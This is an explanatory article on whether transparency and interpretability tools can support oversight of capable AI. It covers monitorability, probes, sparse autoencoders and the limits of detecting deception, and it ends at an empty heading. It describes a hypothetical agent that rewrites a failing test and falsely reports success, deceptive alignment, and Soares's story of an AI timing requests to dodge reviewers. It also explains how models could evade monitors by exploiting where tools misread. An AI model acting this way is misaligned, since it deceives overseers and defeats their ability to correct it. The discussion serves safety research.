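# Optimism and pessimism about transparency as a basis for overseeing powerful AI

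## What transparency and oversight mean, and what is in dispute

In AI safety research, transparency is the degree to which someone overseeing an AI model can find out what the model is computing and why. (The word can also mean a company's disclosure of its safety practices, which is a separate subject.) Many plans for keeping powerful AI safe depend on people, or AI systems they trust, being able to see what a model is thinking and stop it if it deceives or manipulates them. Researchers have disagreed since at least 2019 about whether this will work once models become very capable.

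### Why a trained model is opaque

An ordinary program follows instructions that a programmer wrote. If an accounting program rounds a figure up, somebody can find the line of source code that does the rounding. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, has no such line. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for multiplying and adding them. The model takes in text as numbers, runs the arithmetic, and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text.

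Developers usually start with random weights. They show the model a passage, compare its guess about what comes next with the actual text, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. They repeat this over an enormous body of text. In a later stage called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights so that whatever led to high scores becomes more likely.

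The developers therefore choose the recipe, the data and the scoring, but nobody chooses the procedure that the weights carry out. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei quotes his Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah as saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built". The systems are opaque even to their developers; Anthropic can print out every weight in its own models, but it lacks an account of what the weights do together.

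This matters for honesty because a grader often sees only results. If the grader cannot always check the work, a habit of claiming to have finished tasks can earn the same score as finishing them.

### One false report

Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a model that can run programs and take other actions, to repair its billing software until forty automated tests pass. The agent gets thirty-nine to pass but cannot fix the last fault, so it rewrites the fortieth test so that it always passes. It then reports, "All forty tests pass. The task is complete."

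Developers already look for this sort of conduct. The failures OpenAI tests for include concealing or misrepresenting obstacles to completing a task (*How we measure alignment*). In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano (2026) argues that current training methods produce models that want high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. Christiano co-invented one of the standard training methods and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

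The overseer is whoever reads the evidence and decides whether to trust, correct or stop the agent. It may be the engineer who asked for the repair, or a safety team, but often it is another model. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes it as typical for one frontier AI agent to monitor another.

Whether the report is deception depends on what lies behind it. Deception means causing someone to believe what the deceiver takes to be false, in order to gain by it. If the agent's computation registers that the fault remains and it reports success to get a better score, that is deception. If the agent misread the test results, it made a mistake. The engineer sees the same two sentences either way, and the right response differs: a mistake calls for better checking, and deception calls into question everything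 else the agent has reported. (Words like "takes to be false" refer here to the information and aims that drive a model's behaviour. They imply nothing about consciousness.)

Manipulation is steering someone's judgment by means that bypass good reasons. It can work entirely through true statements, in which case a tool that detects falsehoods would not catch it. The agent might report that thirty-nine tests pass, add that the release deadline is an hour away, and mention that the last five reviews of its work found nothing wrong. All three statements could be true, and the engineer might still approve the release without asking about the fortieth test.

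A larger worry is deceptive alignment, in which a model with unwanted goals behaves well in training because it understands that it is being trained. Such a model would report every failed test honestly during training, because a false report would lead its developers to change it, and would start to lie only after release. A single false report about billing software does not prove deceptive alignment, since a model can lie for an immediate reward without any long-range plan.

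The engineer could try to settle the matter with a black-box test, which uses only a model's inputs and outputs. She gives the agent a hundred repair jobs whose true state she knows and counts the false reports. This is easy to do and often informative, but a known weakness is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports an OpenAI study of how often six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation, which leaves out any suspicions they didn't write down. Depending on the model, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes that OpenAI analysed from real use of Codex, its coding agent.

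Models do not always behave better in tests than in real use. OpenAI found that models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test instead of the task) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in real use. So black-box tests are somewhat informative even when the model suspects it is being tested. They are weakest at detecting deceptive alignment, because the theory predicts that a deceptively aligned model will behave well when tested.

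### Looking past the output

A transparency tool is any technique that turns a model's internal computation or written reasoning into information an overseer can use. Some tools come from interpretability, the research that explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal numbers. In the billing example, when the agent writes "all forty tests pass", such a tool might detect a pattern of internal activity that usually accompanies false statements.

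Other tools examine the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* describes it as a scratchpad on which a model works out what to do next. The agent may have written there that the last fault looks too hard to fix and that changing the test would be quicker. A monitor that reads this catches the false report before the engineer opens it.

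Researchers use "monitorability" to mean how well a monitor can predict a model's misbehaviour from what it can observe, especially the model's chain of thought. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines the term more broadly to include a system's actions, its outputs and any other available evidence.

People hope transparency will expose deception because a deceptive AI controls what it says, but faking its own thought seems harder. To hide the fortieth test, the agent has to remember that the fault remains and what it has told the engineer instead. It must hold that information in its internal activity or its notes long enough to shape the next message. Amodei compares relying on outward behaviour to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may teach you something, but you would not depend on them. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to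 control their chains of thought, and that's good* gave this hope some direct support, reporting that the leading reasoning models had little ability to control what they wrote on the scratchpad.

Pessimists raise three doubts about relying on transparency for oversight. First, the evidence may be incomplete, because a model can do part of its work without writing it down and nobody can yet read all of its internal activity. Second, the model may adapt to being read. Christiano holds that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and a penalty on suspicious-looking thoughts could have the same effect. Third, overseers may be unable to keep up with a model that writes code and arguments faster and better than they can.

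### The chain from thought to action

For transparency to prevent harm, five things have to hold in order: thought, readable trace, tool, overseer, action.

1. Thought. The misconduct has to involve some computation that differs from the honest case. Suppose training has merely left the agent with a habit of ending every job with "the task is complete". The report is just as false, but there is no intention to mislead for anyone to find.
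2. Readable trace. The thought has to leave something that an outsider could in principle decode. Understanding AI describes a recent change to OpenAI's model architecture that lets models think for longer before each piece of written reasoning. This seems to make them more capable, and it may leave less on the page.
3. Tool. The tool has to pick the trace out and report it correctly. A summary of forty pages of reasoning can drop the one sentence about the rewritten test.
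4. Overseer. The reader has to understand the evidence and give it the right weight. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) covers an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and the organisation SaferAI, who point out that a coding agent sends its own explanation along with its code, and that human reviewers tend to go along with it.
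5. Action. Someone needs the authority and the time to step in. AISI describes monitoring as useful because detection triggers automated safeguards or human review. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's review of its internal coding agents covers about 99.9% of their traffic but arrives about thirty minutes later, so a warning can come after the code has gone in. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers also found a named role that can approve temporary use of a model before an audit ends, and no publicly named role that can withdraw the approval.

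Giving an overseer more information does not guarantee that it will catch more violations. Exame reports a simulated security exercise in which AISI had one OpenAI model check records of violations by another. The checking model missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's documentation does not give the number of records or explain the difference, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other settings.

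Oversight fails if any of the five links fails. If each link held 90% of the time, independently of the others, oversight would catch only about 59% of false reports (0.9⁵). The 90% figure is invented, and the assumption of independence is doubtful. A model that can keep its reasoning clean can probably also write a persuasive report, so failures may cluster in the most capable models. On the other hand, an overseer with several tools that read different traces gets more than one chance at the second and third links.

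### How the dispute developed

The early case for optimism appears in Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, hoped that developers could inspect a model before release, discard it if it had learned the wrong thing, and try again. Hubinger limited this hope to models that do not actively try to deceive the tools, and repeated a warning from Olah and his co-authors that a model trained to look good under inspection may learn to fool the inspectors. Other researchers soon objected that their colleagues were hopeful by default. Some added that a tool that condenses a model into a readable description must omit some details, and that a deceptive model could hide its deception in them.

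By 2025 the ambition for interpretability had grown, and Amodei wanted a "brain scan" that would reveal a model's tendency to lie or seek power. He said he would bet strongly on interpretability reaching that point within five to ten years, but he feared that extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. In the same year, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organisations drew attention to the scratchpad where models write out their reasoning. Their paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), was subtitled "A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety". A few months later the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took a similar view. Its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) welcomed the chance to look inside the "black box" and warned that technical and commercial pressures could end that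 opportunity.

Later findings about the most capable models were more worrying. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than its predecessor. This finding rests largely on tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. Two months later, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how well models reason without a chain of thought and how far they can control one. They called these imperfect proxies, but concluded from them that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they scale. In December, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported that AISI's pre-release testing showed many of the properties that make oversight possible were weakening,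 "some faster than we anticipated".

Hardly anyone in this history is simply for or against transparency. In the same document that announced the decline, OpenAI called preserving a monitorable chain of thought a core research goal and concluded that developers also need ways to audit a model that do not depend on its written reasoning. Amodei expects the technology he is betting on to work but doubts that it will be ready in time. "Optimist" and "pessimist" therefore work best as names for positions on particular links. One researcher may expect a model's internal activity to stay readable but doubt that a company under commercial pressure would withdraw a product because of it, while another may trust the company to act but expect the traces to disappear first.

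## What a transparency tool would have to show

Suppose the engineer in the billing example has a tool that reads the agent's internal activity. She could ask what one component does, whether the agent is lying in a particular message, or whether anything in the agent would lead it to deceive her later. Each question is much harder than the one before, and the last matters most for a powerful model. Evan Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022) arranges such questions by difficulty. In strategy games, a tech tree shows which technologies a player must acquire before others become available. Hubinger presented his tree as a guess about the order of progress and expected parts of it to be wrong.

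### Four distinctions

Transparency can come from inspecting a finished model, from rewarding a model during training for being easy to understand, or from choosing an architecture (the basic layout of the model's computation) that is easier to read from the outset. Hubinger welcomes better architectures but doesn't expect them to be enough, so his tree mostly covers inspection and training.

A tool can support a claim about one part of a model or about the whole model. "Neuron 10 in layer 8 detects cats" is about one neuron (a small computing unit in the model). "Some neuron in this model detects cats" is about the whole model. Hubinger calls the first kind of understanding "best-case" transparency and the second "worst-case" transparency. One commenter found these names confusing and proposed "partial" and "comprehensive" instead.

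Some transparency tools stop working once developers use their output to train a model. Suppose a tool indicates that a model cares about gold coins, and the developers start rewarding the model whenever the tool indicates that it doesn't. If the tool is robust to training, a model that earns the reward has stopped caring about gold coins. Otherwise, the model may care about them as much as before, and training may have changed only the tool's output.

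Finally, a model may or may not be deceptive. Hubinger uses the word to mean deceptively aligned, not merely able to lie. A billing agent that lies about the fortieth test for an immediate reward would not be deceptive in his sense, and tools that fail against a deceptively aligned model might still catch the agent.

### Eight levels

| Level | Question | Scope | Must it work on deceptive models? |
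|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What do the parts of a trained model do? | Parts | No |
| 2 | Why did training produce those parts? | Parts | No |
| 3 | Can developers train on a tool's reports about parts and still trust them? | Parts | No |
| 4 | Does a given structure exist anywhere in the model? | Whole model | No |
| 5 | Why did training produce that structure? | Whole model | No |
| 6 | Can developers train a way of thinking out of the whole model? | Whole model | No |
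| 7 | Did deceptive alignment develop during training? | Whole model | Yes |
| 8 | Can developers train existing deception away? | Whole model | Yes |

Interpretability researchers already do level 1 work. Hubinger saw no obstacle to it except scale, and he thought everything else depends on it, because researchers who have never properly understood one part can easily fool themselves about the whole. But level 1 cannot rule out deception, which could be in the parts that nobody has explained or in how the explained parts interact. A model that knows about the tools could also adopt a simple policy of rarely thinking about deception.

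Level 2 also requires explaining how each part developed during training. Researchers had recently found, for example, that standard language models change abruptly in training when they acquire components for continuing repeated patterns (having seen "A B", they predict "B" after the next "A"). At level 3, the tools have to keep working even when they are used to train the model. In 2022, Hubinger described progress on level 3 as essentially nonexistent. He expected it to require level 2, because someone who can see why training changed a weight can tell whether the change made the model clearer or exploited a flaw in the tool.

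At level 4, the claims become worst-case. Researchers could reliably say whether a model has learned a certain fact, or whether it contains a process that searches for ways to reach a goal, provided the model isn't trying to evade the tools. Hubinger recommends auditing games, in which one team hides a flaw and another looks for it, for making progress on this level. At level 5, researchers could explain how training produced whatever they found at level 4.

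Level 6 is where Hubinger starts to believe that solving alignment is "solidly within reach". Developers could then give a model whatever worst-case properties they wanted, as long as it never became deceptive. They would still have to know which properties to ask for, but he considers that the easier problem.

Hubinger puts the tipping point at level 6, even though he regards deceptive alignment as the biggest danger and level 6 tools don't work on deceptive models. He proposes "precursor checking", in which developers look for something that deception requires and keep it from forming, so that their tools never have to work on a deceptive model. For example, a model that behaves well now in order to act differently after release has to plan far ahead. If developers could hold the whole model to a short planning horizon throughout training, it should never become deceptively aligned.

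The check is worthless if a model can become deceptive without the precursor. Hubinger suggests this could happen if a model with a short horizon cooperates with later versions of itself and so acts like one with a long horizon. The precursor is also hard to remove in practice, because customers want agents that can carry out long tasks, and models need the precursor to be useful in this way.

Levels 7 and 8 are for models that are already deceptive. Hubinger thinks even level 7 is harder than level 6, because the tool has to withstand a deceptive model rather than gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights in small steps. Gradient descent has direct access to every weight and usually far more computing power than the model has when it runs, but it is a simple process whose steps researchers might learn to follow. A deceptive model may be at least as clever as a person.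 It could decide to behave well until something very strange happens and only then reconsider, which requires no knowledge of how the tools work. Hubinger guesses that people could learn to think in ways that beat any lie detector that current neuroscience could build. He grants that the comparison is imperfect, since researchers can see a model's neurons better than a person's, while a model may have more control over its own thinking.

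This is a problem for levels 4 and 5, whose guarantees cover only non-deceptive models, because without level 7 nobody can tell whether a model is deceptive. Level 6 may avoid the problem, because enforcing the absence of a precursor to deception is itself a reason to believe that the model isn't deceptive. Hubinger also doesn't think developers need to reach level 8, which he calls the "holy grail", because they don't have to train deception away if it never forms.

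The tree's claims about what depends on what rest on argument, without experimental support. One critic doubted that understanding a network's parts leads to worst-case claims at all. The critic thought researchers first need a way to find sections of a network that interact with the rest only through a limited channel, so that they can rule out every other interaction. Another objected that the tree treats AI models as if they did not change. Researchers might quickly reach level 6 for small networks that recognise handwritten digits, but this might help very little with language models or whatever replaces them.

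### Why absence is harder to show than presence

One discovery can establish that something is present. If the engineer finds a component that records what she believes about the fortieth test separately from the true result, she has good reason to investigate. If she finds no such component, one may still exist, because she could have looked in the wrong place or failed to recognise it. The record could be spread over many components that each look harmless. It could also be inactive on every input she tried, since a deceptively aligned model might misbehave only in situations that are hard to simulate.

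Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, writes in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that researchers can find evidence for or against a hypothesis. But rigorously proving that a model has no circuits for deception "seems incredibly hard", he writes, because researchers might have missed them.

Oversight still needs the negative claim, because one exception may be enough to cause the harm. An engineer who knows that the component that reads test results is accurate doesn't thereby know whether the component that writes the report is honest. Hubinger says that alignment is primarily a worst-case property, since developers need to know that "no part of the model is dangerous" and not just that "this part of the model is safe".

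Black-box tests cannot establish such a claim either, which is part of the case for looking inside. Amodei uses the example of jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to do what its developers have forbidden. Developers testing from outside can find a jailbreak only by stumbling on one that works, and the number of possible tricks is huge. He hopes that looking inside might let them block all jailbreaks systematically. That would cover the worst case, which no amount of testing could do.

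Other optimists would accept a partial understanding of models. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described his team's move from seeking complete understanding to work that it can check on today's models and tie to specific safety goals. Rob Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, says that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people "muddle through" if other techniques fill the gaps.

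How reassuring 90% coverage is depends on where the gaps are. Suppose a deceptive plan relies on one concept that comes up on ten separate occasions. If the tool can read the concept but misses it at random a tenth of the time, it will almost certainly catch it at least once. If the concept belongs to the tenth that the tool never reads, the tool will miss it all ten times. The overseer then has to ask whether the plan is more likely than other content to fall in that unread tenth.

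### Whether a tool's errors are neutral

In 2019, Matthew Barnett, a researcher who wrote about transparency that year, replied to a sceptic who had asked what happens when overseers look inside a model and hit one of the 10–15% of cases in which their account of it is wrong. Barnett argued that such errors only limit how well people can inspect the model. He said that the error rate might be quite low, and that there was no reason to assume the model was working against its overseers in just those cases. What it did there could be good or bad, but would probably not be purposely catastrophic. He pointed out that engineers show a bridge is safe by using slightly wrong approximations instead of quantum mechanics, and don't worry that the bridge will seek out the places where the approximations fail.

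This is a good reply for many systems. Another participant in the same discussion defended transparency on similar grounds, arguing that if AI improves gradually and the first failure isn't fatal, ordinary engineering practice may be reliable enough, as it usually is elsewhere. The sceptic accepted this as a reason to expect people to notice problems, but remained doubtful about using transparency to fix them.

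The bridge comparison fails when the model chooses where the errors fall. Say a tool misreads 10% of a model's internal activity. If a harmful plan is equally likely to be anywhere in that activity, the tool misses it 10% of the time. If the model can tell roughly which 10% the tool misreads and does its planning there, the tool misses the plan nearly every time, although its average accuracy hasn't changed. Barnett came to a similar view within days. He concluded that a model can be expected to work against its overseers in some circumstances, and that naive use of transparency tools can fail when the model is deceptive.

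The errors can stop being neutral even when the system has no ability to choose. In *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* (2023), Arun Jose describes how, in 2000, the computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying the evolution of simulated organisms. Ofria wanted to stop them from replicating faster, so he measured every mutant in an isolated test environment and deleted those that replicated faster than their parents. Organisms evolved that paused their replication in the test and resumed it afterwards. When he made the test harder to recognise, organisms appeared that sped up at random and so passed some of the time. The organisms had no thoughts, so nobody could have found a plan to deceive Ofria by reading them. His filter removed the fast replicators it detected, and the ones it missed multiplied. Training could likewise favour models whose faults a transparency tool misses, if developers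 keep rejecting whatever the tool flags.

### Deceit without a deceptive thought

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes this worry further in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023). He argues that an AI could mislead its operators through a series of mental steps that are each harmless and useful. A tool that looks for deceptive thoughts would then find none.

He illustrates this with a story he calls fanciful and unlikely. An AI designs experiments for a biology laboratory run by people. Its developers have trained it against deception, and it has acquired internal mechanisms that stop deceptive thinking as it begins. One day it prepares an unusually long set of instructions.

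1. A general habit of checking plans for flaws turns up a pattern: longer instructions cause disproportionate delays. The delays occur because people are reviewing the instructions, but the AI has learned not to think about review. It extrapolates and sees a small chance that the laboratory will lock up for 200 years.
2. It studies which instructions cause delays and notices a connection with the operators. Here the mechanisms against deception cut in, and the line of thought stalls.
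3. Another process, whose job is to repair stalled thinking, treats this as a malfunction. It translates the problem into an abstract network of points and weighted links, a format the AI uses for strategy games and for routing traffic through networks.
4. The network includes a point for each operator and weights for how carefully each one checks. A search finds the best route, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send a dozen or so smaller requests first.

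The long instructions now go through with less scrutiny. The mechanisms against deception never fired in step 4, because they had never had to work on abstract networks, and making them fire there might damage the AI's ability to play games or route traffic. (Strictly speaking, the AI manipulates its operators more than it deceives them, since it never sets out to make them believe anything false.)

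Soares concludes that deceptiveness "is not a simple property of thoughts". It is a fact about the world that deceiving the operators would serve the AI's goals, and a capable AI is good at exploiting such facts. Training it to avoid obviously deceptive thoughts would barely limit the AI, but training it not to look at a stalled problem from a new angle would cripple it. He adds that success with early models would be weak evidence, because they have fewer indirect routes to the same result.

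If Soares is right, a model could regularly deceive its overseers even though no part of it plans to deceive. He sees at least two ways to prevent this. Developers could build an AI for which deceiving the operators really wouldn't be useful, so that it could consider the question freely and conclude that it shouldn't. Or they could ensure that it never combines its habits of thought in a way that leads to deception, which he thinks would require a far deeper understanding of the AI's mind than most people expect to need.

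Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, commenting on a draft, thought that people who want non-deceptive AI mostly hope to train it to report its internal workings faithfully, not just to penalise deceptive behaviour. Soares answered that he had met researchers at major laboratories who did seem to propose penalties alone. He added that shallow training in faithful reporting would fail in a similar way, because the AI would understand its own workings without caring about reporting them. Xu also asked why the AI would get around its inhibitions through an abstract network when something more mundane might do. Soares called this a fine question and left it open.

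Other readers objected that the AI in the story applies all its intelligence to the experiments and none to being honest. They argued that an AI that also wanted to be honest would look for ways its plans might mislead people. It would notice that translating a problem into another format can hide something, and would translate the answer back to check. One reader compared such an AI to a company whose staff refuse to evade a rule by hiring contractors to break it. The counterargument was that a desire to be honest is hard to instil, because "avoid deception" covers a wide range of conduct and is a less definite target than "solve this biology problem", and because the AI can't tell a penalty for deceiving from a penalty for getting caught.

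Jose accepts Soares's diagnosis but proposes looking for something different. He thinks the AI could have worked out that its operators were being misled, but nothing made it consider the matter. So he wants researchers to learn what a goal looks like inside a model, read the model's actual goals, and train it until those goals include not deceiving people. He expects this to be very difficult.

The story also supports a more modest hope, because the AI's computation left a trace in the network, a weight for how closely each operator checks. A tool designed to identify plans that depend on the reviewers' attention could have found that trace, provided it could read a format that nobody had prepared it for. Another option is to check results. Ofria solved his problem this way, by tracking replication in the main environment and removing any organism that outpaced its ancestors. Jose warns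 that with an AI the equivalent check may come too late.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a tool has examined a model and found nothing. Simple arithmetic with invented numbers can illustrate how much safer the overseer should feel.

A developer has 1,000 candidate models, of which 100 are deceptive. The tool catches 90% of the deceptive ones and wrongly flags 5% of the others, so 10 deceptive models and 855 others pass. About 1.2% of the 865 models that pass are deceptive, compared with 10% of the original set. Discarding the models that fail, as Olah hoped developers could do, is therefore worthwhile, because it cuts the risk that a model is deceptive by a factor of almost nine.

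If half the candidates were deceptive, 50 of them would pass along with 475 others, so about 9.5% of the models that passed would be deceptive. If 10% were deceptive but had learned to evade the tool, so that it caught only 20% of them, 80 would pass along with the 855 others. About 8.6% of the models that passed would then be deceptive, barely below the 10% the developer started with.

| Share deceptive before the test | Share of passing models that are deceptive, at a 90% catch rate | The same, at a 20% catch rate |
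|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| 50% | 9.5% | 45.7% |

A clean result multiplies the odds of deception, meaning the ratio of deceptive models to the rest, by (1 − catch rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate). With a 5% false-alarm rate, a clean result divides the odds by 9.5 if the catch rate is 90%, but by only about 1.2 if it is 20%. If the catch rate fell to 5%, a clean result would leave the odds unchanged.

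People who agree completely about what the tool displayed can therefore differ by a factor of several hundred in how likely they think the model is to be deceptive. Someone in the top left corner of the table thinks that one passing model in a thousand is deceptive, while someone in the bottom right thinks it is nearly one in two.

Both numbers that separate them are in dispute. David Wheaton argues for a very low prior in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*. He identifies four properties that have to develop before a model can become deceptively aligned. He argues that two of them, long-term goals and awareness of its own situation, are very unlikely to appear in the first stage of training, and he thinks the properties are unlikely to develop in a dangerous order later. Hubinger treats deceptive alignment as the central danger.

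On the catch rate, *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, argues that tools that use a model's internal representations can detect knowledge the model doesn't express, without needing ever more powerful monitors. It reports early signs that such tools hold up under adversarial pressure. Nanda doubts that current research, in interpretability or elsewhere, will produce highly reliable methods for superintelligent systems, but he still thinks interpretability is worth the investment.

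More clean results from the same tool won't settle the argument, because a model that evades it once will probably evade it again. Clean results from different tools could be stronger evidence. Starting from a 50% prior that a model is deceptive, if three tools each caught 90% of deceptive models and failed independently, only about 0.1% of the models that passed all three would be deceptive. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he wants a portfolio of this kind. But if the models had learned to evade all three tools, so that each caught only 20%, the share would still be about 37%.

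The chance that an alarm is correct also depends on the prior. If 10% of models are deceptive and the tool catches 90% of them, two-thirds of the models it flags are deceptive. If only 1% of models are deceptive, that share falls to about 15%. Someone who shares Wheaton's confidence should therefore expect most alarms to be false, and may be inclined to approve a deceptive model that the tool correctly flagged.

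## Reading the model's internal computation

When a tool that reads a model's internals finds no problem, the value of that result depends on how often the tool catches problems that are there. These tools miss things for different reasons. Some detect only the property their builder chose to look for, while others describe whatever is there but get details wrong.

All of them start from the model's activations. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer the token has an activation, a long list of numbers that the layer reads and updates. The list encodes little more than which token it is at the first layer, but by the last layer it determines the model's prediction of the next token. The weights stay the same whatever the model reads, while the activations change with every token. If the billing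 agent's computation registers that the fortieth test is broken while the agent writes "All forty tests pass", that information must be somewhere in the activations.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. To build one that detects lying, an engineer collects true and false statements by the model, records the activations behind each, and fits a formula that separates the two groups. The formula is usually a weighted sum, w·h + b, where h is the activation and w and b are fitted to the examples. If the resulting score passes a threshold, the probe flags the message.

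Probes take so little computing power that a developer can run them on everything a model writes. Nanda recommends them as a first layer of monitoring, followed by a check that takes more computing power when a probe fires.

A probe is trained to detect only the property its builder chose, and it may end up detecting something else. If most of the false statements in the engineer's examples came from role-play, she may have built a role-play detector. Nanda's team gives the example of a lie detector that only catches explicit admissions like "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark but fail on strategic deception. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* acknowledges that probes trained on a few examples of deception generalise surprisingly well, but argues that they only postpone the work of understanding the model. Someone who doesn't know why a probe works has to run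 tests to find out where it stops working.

Researchers can also see patterns that aren't there. Neuroscientists once put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations, and the standard analyses of the time picked out brain regions predictive of social emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that AI research has the same problem, because probes and several more elaborate tools can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. A good check on any finding is therefore whether the tool gives the same result on an untrained network.

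In a technique called steering, researchers add the direction that a probe reads to the model's activations, or subtract it, and see whether the model behaves differently. Unlike a probe's accuracy alone, a change in behavior gives some evidence that the model uses the information.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Interpretability would be much easier if each neuron stood for one concept. Some neurons in image models do. Amodei describes one that detects cars partly by responding to wheel detectors firing below. But when he and Olah turned to language models in 2021, they found the vast majority of neurons responded to an incoherent mix of words and concepts.

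Researchers settled on superposition to explain why anyone inspecting a single neuron sees fragments of many concepts. In superposition, a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This is possible because, while a list of two numbers has room for only two directions at right angles, a list of thousands has room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles. Concepts stored this way interfere with each other very little as long as only a few are active at once. In 2023, Olah's *Interpretability Dreams* treated superposition as the problem to solve first and scaling up to large models as a later one.

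A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simpler network that tries to undo the mixing. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction in the dictionary, and each f is how strongly that direction is present. The autoencoder learns the dictionary during training, which penalises it for rebuilding the activation badly and for using many entries at once. Researchers call the entries features. They name a feature by looking at the passages that activate it most, or have another AI model do this.

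The method turns an activation into a short list of named features. Its main advantage over a probe is that researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, including one for hedging or hesitating and one for genres of music that express discontent. When Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

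Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million is about 3% of them. The autoencoder also rebuilds activations imperfectly, and whatever it leaves out has no name. Its dictionary may lack concepts that were rare in the text its developers trained it on, so it might have a feature for failing tests but none for "the engineer believes the tests pass", which is the concept that matters in the billing case.

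### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing is a way to study how a model gets from one feature to the next, which a list of features doesn't show. A researcher picks a prompt and a response, and software estimates how much each feature contributed to later features and to the response, then maps these effects in a graph. For example, when a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin".

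Each graph covers a single response, and the model may work differently on the next prompt. The graphs also miss anything that the features they are built from don't capture. In 2025, Amodei wrote that researchers, working by hand, had found only a small number of the millions of circuits he expected to exist.

Even a simple behaviour can involve many parts of a model. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao recalls a 2022 study in which the circuit for one simple behaviour contained over two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Each head had 64 channels, and the study didn't attempt to explain the model's other main type of component. A commenter on Gao's essay added that networks repair themselves. When researchers switch off a component to see what it does, others can compensate, which makes the component look less important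 than it was.

### Natural language autoencoders

In 2026, Anthropic published two methods that translate activations into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the more ambitious one, which uses two language models that start as copies of the model under study.

1. The verbaliser receives one activation and writes a description of it, up to about 500 tokens long.
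2. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
3. Training rewards the pair according to how close the rebuilt activation is to the original.

If the description omits something important, the reconstructor can't recover it, so the verbaliser has to learn to include it. Before this training, the researchers train both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of ordinary text. After that first stage, the descriptions typically account for 30–40% of the variation in the activations, and by the end they account for 60–80%.

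A description can score well without being true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse, so it was apparently relying on their ordinary meaning. The researchers still think enough further training would probably produce a code.

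False details are a bigger problem today. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser wrongly described the text as mentioning a particular chronicle. Such errors are common, and they did not become rarer with training. Descriptions are more often right about a passage's theme than about names or quotations, and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. But the researchers could check only claims about the text the model was given. An overseer needs claims about the model's internal reasoning, and there are no known correct answers to check those against.

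They therefore also tested whether the descriptions capture something the model uses. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 completes the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the line break already mentions rabbits. The researchers changed the rabbits to mice in the description, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference. This could make the model end the line on "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", but it worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were garbled.

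Because the verbaliser is a capable language model, it could draw conclusions that the activation doesn't contain. If the billing agent's activation encodes failing tests and an approaching deadline, the verbaliser might add that the agent is planning to cheat, because that is how such stories usually go. A probe is too simple to add inferences like this. A model may also hold information that it can't put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour that someone trained into it. The researchers don't know whether their method would detect such information.

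Writing hundreds of tokens about every activation also takes a lot of compute, which makes it impractical on transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. Real audits often involve longer transcripts, so the overseer has to choose which activations to examine.

### The Jacobian lens

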